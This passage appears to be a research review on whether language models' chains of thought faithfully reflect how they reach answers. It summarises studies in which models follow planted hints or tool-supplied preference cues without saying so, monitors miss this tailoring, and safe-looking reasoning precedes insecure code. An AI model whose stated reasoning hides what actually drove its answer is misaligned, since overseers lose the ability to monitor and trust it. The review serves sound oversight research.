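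A sufficient chain may also have had no part in choosing the answer. Two models could write the same chain and answer B, though one works out the answer as it writes and the other's internal state already determines B before it writes the first word of its justification. If both models read their final answer off the chain, then with the chain held fixed, both still answer B however the prompt changes, so the chain is sufficient for both.

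In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "post-hoc reasoning" to mean a chain written to justify a predetermined answer. They point out that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so there is no ground truth for whether a single chain is faithful. Instead, two experts read over 1,000 chains from four models and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. They judged 23% of the chains with right answers and 52% of those with wrong answers to be unfaithful, and attributed about two-fifths of the unfaithful chains to post-hoc reasoning. The experts agreed well with each other, but they could judge only how a chain reads, so well-written post-hoc reasoning would pass.

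### Hints that the chain does not mention

Planted hints avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter knows what changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each without a hint and with six kinds of hint. The hints included a user's suggestion, a supposed earlier answer by the model, and data that appeared to reveal the answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and Young measured how often the chain of thought in those runs mentioned the hint's influence.

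The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same kinds of hint. Young's models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases, and the user's suggestion in 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a reader who sees only the answer misses most of them.

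Small differences between these rates mean little, because when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

When a model works as an agent, a hint can also reach it through a tool, such as a search of the user's e-mail. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. A typical task was about a county board's vote on resettling refugees, with clues to the user's politics in a profile, messages or browsing history. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The clues either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it.

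Answers followed the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue. For all 15 models, the chain included this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Answers that followed the preference without this decision appearing in the chain were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the clue came from a tool. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four.

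These omissions matter for monitoring chains of thought. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as a monitor, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time. Showing it the chain too raised this by one to two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when a tool had supplied the clue.

Neither study held the chain fixed while removing the hint, so the results don't separate the two routes in the table above. Gema and colleagues state that their measure doesn't test whether the chain caused the answer. Young's method also counts only runs where the hint changed the answer, so it leaves out questions where either the evidence or the hint would have been enough on its own.

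### Sufficiency as low uncertainty

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted measures that work without planting a hint for every task. They treat the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A as linked variables, and require three properties of a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
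- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can have one property without the others. The hint that changes the answer but not the chain violates completeness.

Their sufficiency is much weaker than a guarantee. They give the chain to a separate reference model and measure the entropy of its prediction for the answer. If it gives B a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but some change to the prompt could still make the original model answer A. Low entropy also doesn't show that the predicted answer is right.

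Completeness is closer to the sufficient-subset claim. To measure it, Jia and colleagues stop the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt and compare the new answer probabilities with the old ones. This tests only one alteration, like the test that replaces left-out words with masks. The prompt can also still affect the answer indirectly. The model computed the vectors at the chain's positions while it could still attend to the prompt, so they can carry information that the chain's words do not. Changing the prompt and recomputing everything would also test for this indirect effect.

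A third kind of measure uses gradients, which show how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in each token's vector. Stronger responses to the chain's tokens than to the prompt's suggest that the model relies on the chain, and the reverse suggests that it takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four judge models classified 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains as acknowledging the hint, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. One measure of necessity, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the chain, gave the opposite ranking. This validation is weak because even a meaningless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

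### Removing, cutting and corrupting steps

Other experiments change the chain and leave the prompt alone. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, took chains from 16 models and removed one sentence at a time. They call a sentence necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when that sentence is the only one left. The table shows the shares of necessary and sufficient sentences for five of the models on film reviews and school mathematics.

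| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | Mathematics: necessary | Mathematics: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models don't use their chains of thought, but that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, do. The figures for reviews make this doubtful. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed after seeing a single sentence would recover its answer about half the time. o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. That would also inflate its necessity score.

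Low necessity doesn't show that a chain is useless either, because a chain that states the decisive fact twice has no necessary sentence. One sentence can be "sufficient" in this test merely because the model can solve an easy problem without a chain. The test covers only one shortened chain and doesn't vary the prompt.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) defines a step's sufficiency as the average rise in the probability of the answer when the step is intact rather than perturbed, with the rest of the chain perturbed in both cases. If keeping the step intact raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its sufficiency is 0.4, although the model would still give another answer 40% of the time with the step intact.

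Cutting a chain of thought short can show when the answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains after each sentence, had the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text consisted of rechecks or doubts about an answer that no longer changed.

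Scalena and colleagues then randomly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for competition problems. With 20% of the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers altered, the shares were 27% and 72%. The later steps therefore affect some answers, since 28% changed when half the numbers were altered after the boundary, although the researchers say these steps have little or no influence.

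They call the chain up to the boundary sufficient because the model gives the same answer after reading that part as it does after the full chain. This again tests only one prompt. They also left out every problem the model could solve without a chain, which are the ones where the answer is most likely to have been settled before the chain begins.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B on 21,238 continuations.

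| Questions | Accuracy without changes | Error carried through to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The sets contained different kinds of error, so Jia and Mu also made matched comparisons. Altered numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, while altered wording carried through in only 6.5% on school mathematics. Difficulty therefore seems to matter far more than the kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but a model trained specifically to reason carried fewer errors through.

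These results suggest that a chain of thought would often fail a sufficiency check on easy problems, because the model can answer without it. If a model corrects "3 × 4 = 15" by going back to the question, its answer will probably also change when the question changes and the chain doesn't. The chain would pass more often on hard problems, where a wrong chain would also be more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

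### Bounding the answers that follow a chain

Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that proves something about individual chains. They applied BEAVER, which bounds the probability that a response passes a test, to two reasoning models. The input was the prompt and a finished chain, so each model had only the answer left to generate.

Wadhwa and colleagues used ten prompts that pressed the model to write toxic text and ten that pressed it to write insecure code. They drew 50 chains per prompt from each model, or 500 per model and task. A simple program labelled a chain for toxic text as safe if its last three paragraphs stated a refusal. A chain for code counted as safe if its last code block passed a security checker. BEAVER then examined all the answers of up to 32 tokens that could follow the chain, and certified the answer as risky if the probability of passing was provably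 below 90%.

| Model | Task | Safe chains | Answer certified risky after a safe chain | After any other chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxic text | 103 | 6 (5.8%) | 232 of 397 (58%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxic text | 301 | 9 (3.0%) | 101 of 199 (51%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 49 | 11 (22%) | 219 of 451 (49%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Insecure code | 164 | 80 (49%) | 285 of 336 (85%) |

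The chain of thought clearly helps predict whether the answer will be risky, since risky answers are much less common after safe chains than after other chains. But for code, a monitor that relied on the chain would often be wrong.

In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain stopped just before the line where the security flaw would appear, and the answer then added that line. The draft had passed only because it was incomplete. The chain failed to reveal the risk, but the figures for code don't show that the models abandoned a safer solution.

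The low figures for toxic text are also less reassuring than they look. A refusal can take many forms, each improbable, so BEAVER often couldn't determine whether the answer was safe. Of the 301 refusing chains from Qwen3, it certified nine answers as risky and one as safe, and left the other 291 undecided. The 3.0% is therefore a lower limit on the share of risky answers in this sample.

The bounds for each chain are proven and cover every possible answer, including ones that sampling would almost never produce. They hold only for that model, prompt, chain and test, at the standard sampling temperature.

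The percentages, in contrast, depend on which chains and prompts the researchers happened to draw. If 50 random chains for a single prompt all led to safe answers, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5.8% of that prompt's chains lead to anything else. Generalising to other prompts is much less secure, because all 500 chains come from the same ten prompts. The chain drawn also mattered, since for R1-Distill nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

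Each certified failure refutes a sufficiency claim. A sufficient chain must guarantee a safe answer for every allowed prompt, and the original prompt is always allowed, so a refusing chain that is followed by a risky answer on that prompt isn't sufficient. A certificate of safety doesn't establish sufficiency, because BEAVER kept the prompt fixed.

### What a guarantee over prompts would add

A full check would combine BEAVER's coverage of answers with coverage of every allowed prompt. Hint experiments test only a few hints that somebody thought of, whereas a proof would show that no hint on the allowed list directly influences the answer once the chain is written, even through the chain's internal vectors.

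This is already possible for short lists. If a hint can name one of four options or be absent, there are five possible prompts, and running the model on each with the chain held fixed shows whether the most likely answer changes. If the prompt has several removable sentences, the deletion algorithm could find which of them the answer still depends on. If the hint is one of these and the chain never mentions it, the counterexample proves that the hint has a direct effect on the answer that the chain leaves out.

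Checking a large set of prompts requires a transformer verifier. Fixing the chain's words gives the verifier only limited help, because attention still makes the vectors at those words' positions depend on the prompt, and a chain can be thousands of tokens long.

Even a successful proof would miss a hint that acted by changing the chain. To exclude that, the guarantee would have to cover every chain the model might have written, and BEAVER already has difficulty with answers of 32 tokens. It is more practical to sample 185 chains with the hint and 185 without it, which is enough to estimate how often the model answers B in each case to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence for each estimate. Comparing the two estimates measures the hint's total effect, whether it acts directly on the answer or through the chain, but can't establish that the hint produced B in one particular run.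 Someone must also decide whether each chain mentions the hint, and Young's three classifiers show how much that judgement can vary.

The proof also wouldn't show when the model settled on its answer. To detect this point, the commitment boundary, Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. On one set of mathematics problems, the classifiers detected the boundary within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's chains, but in only 62% of Gemma's.
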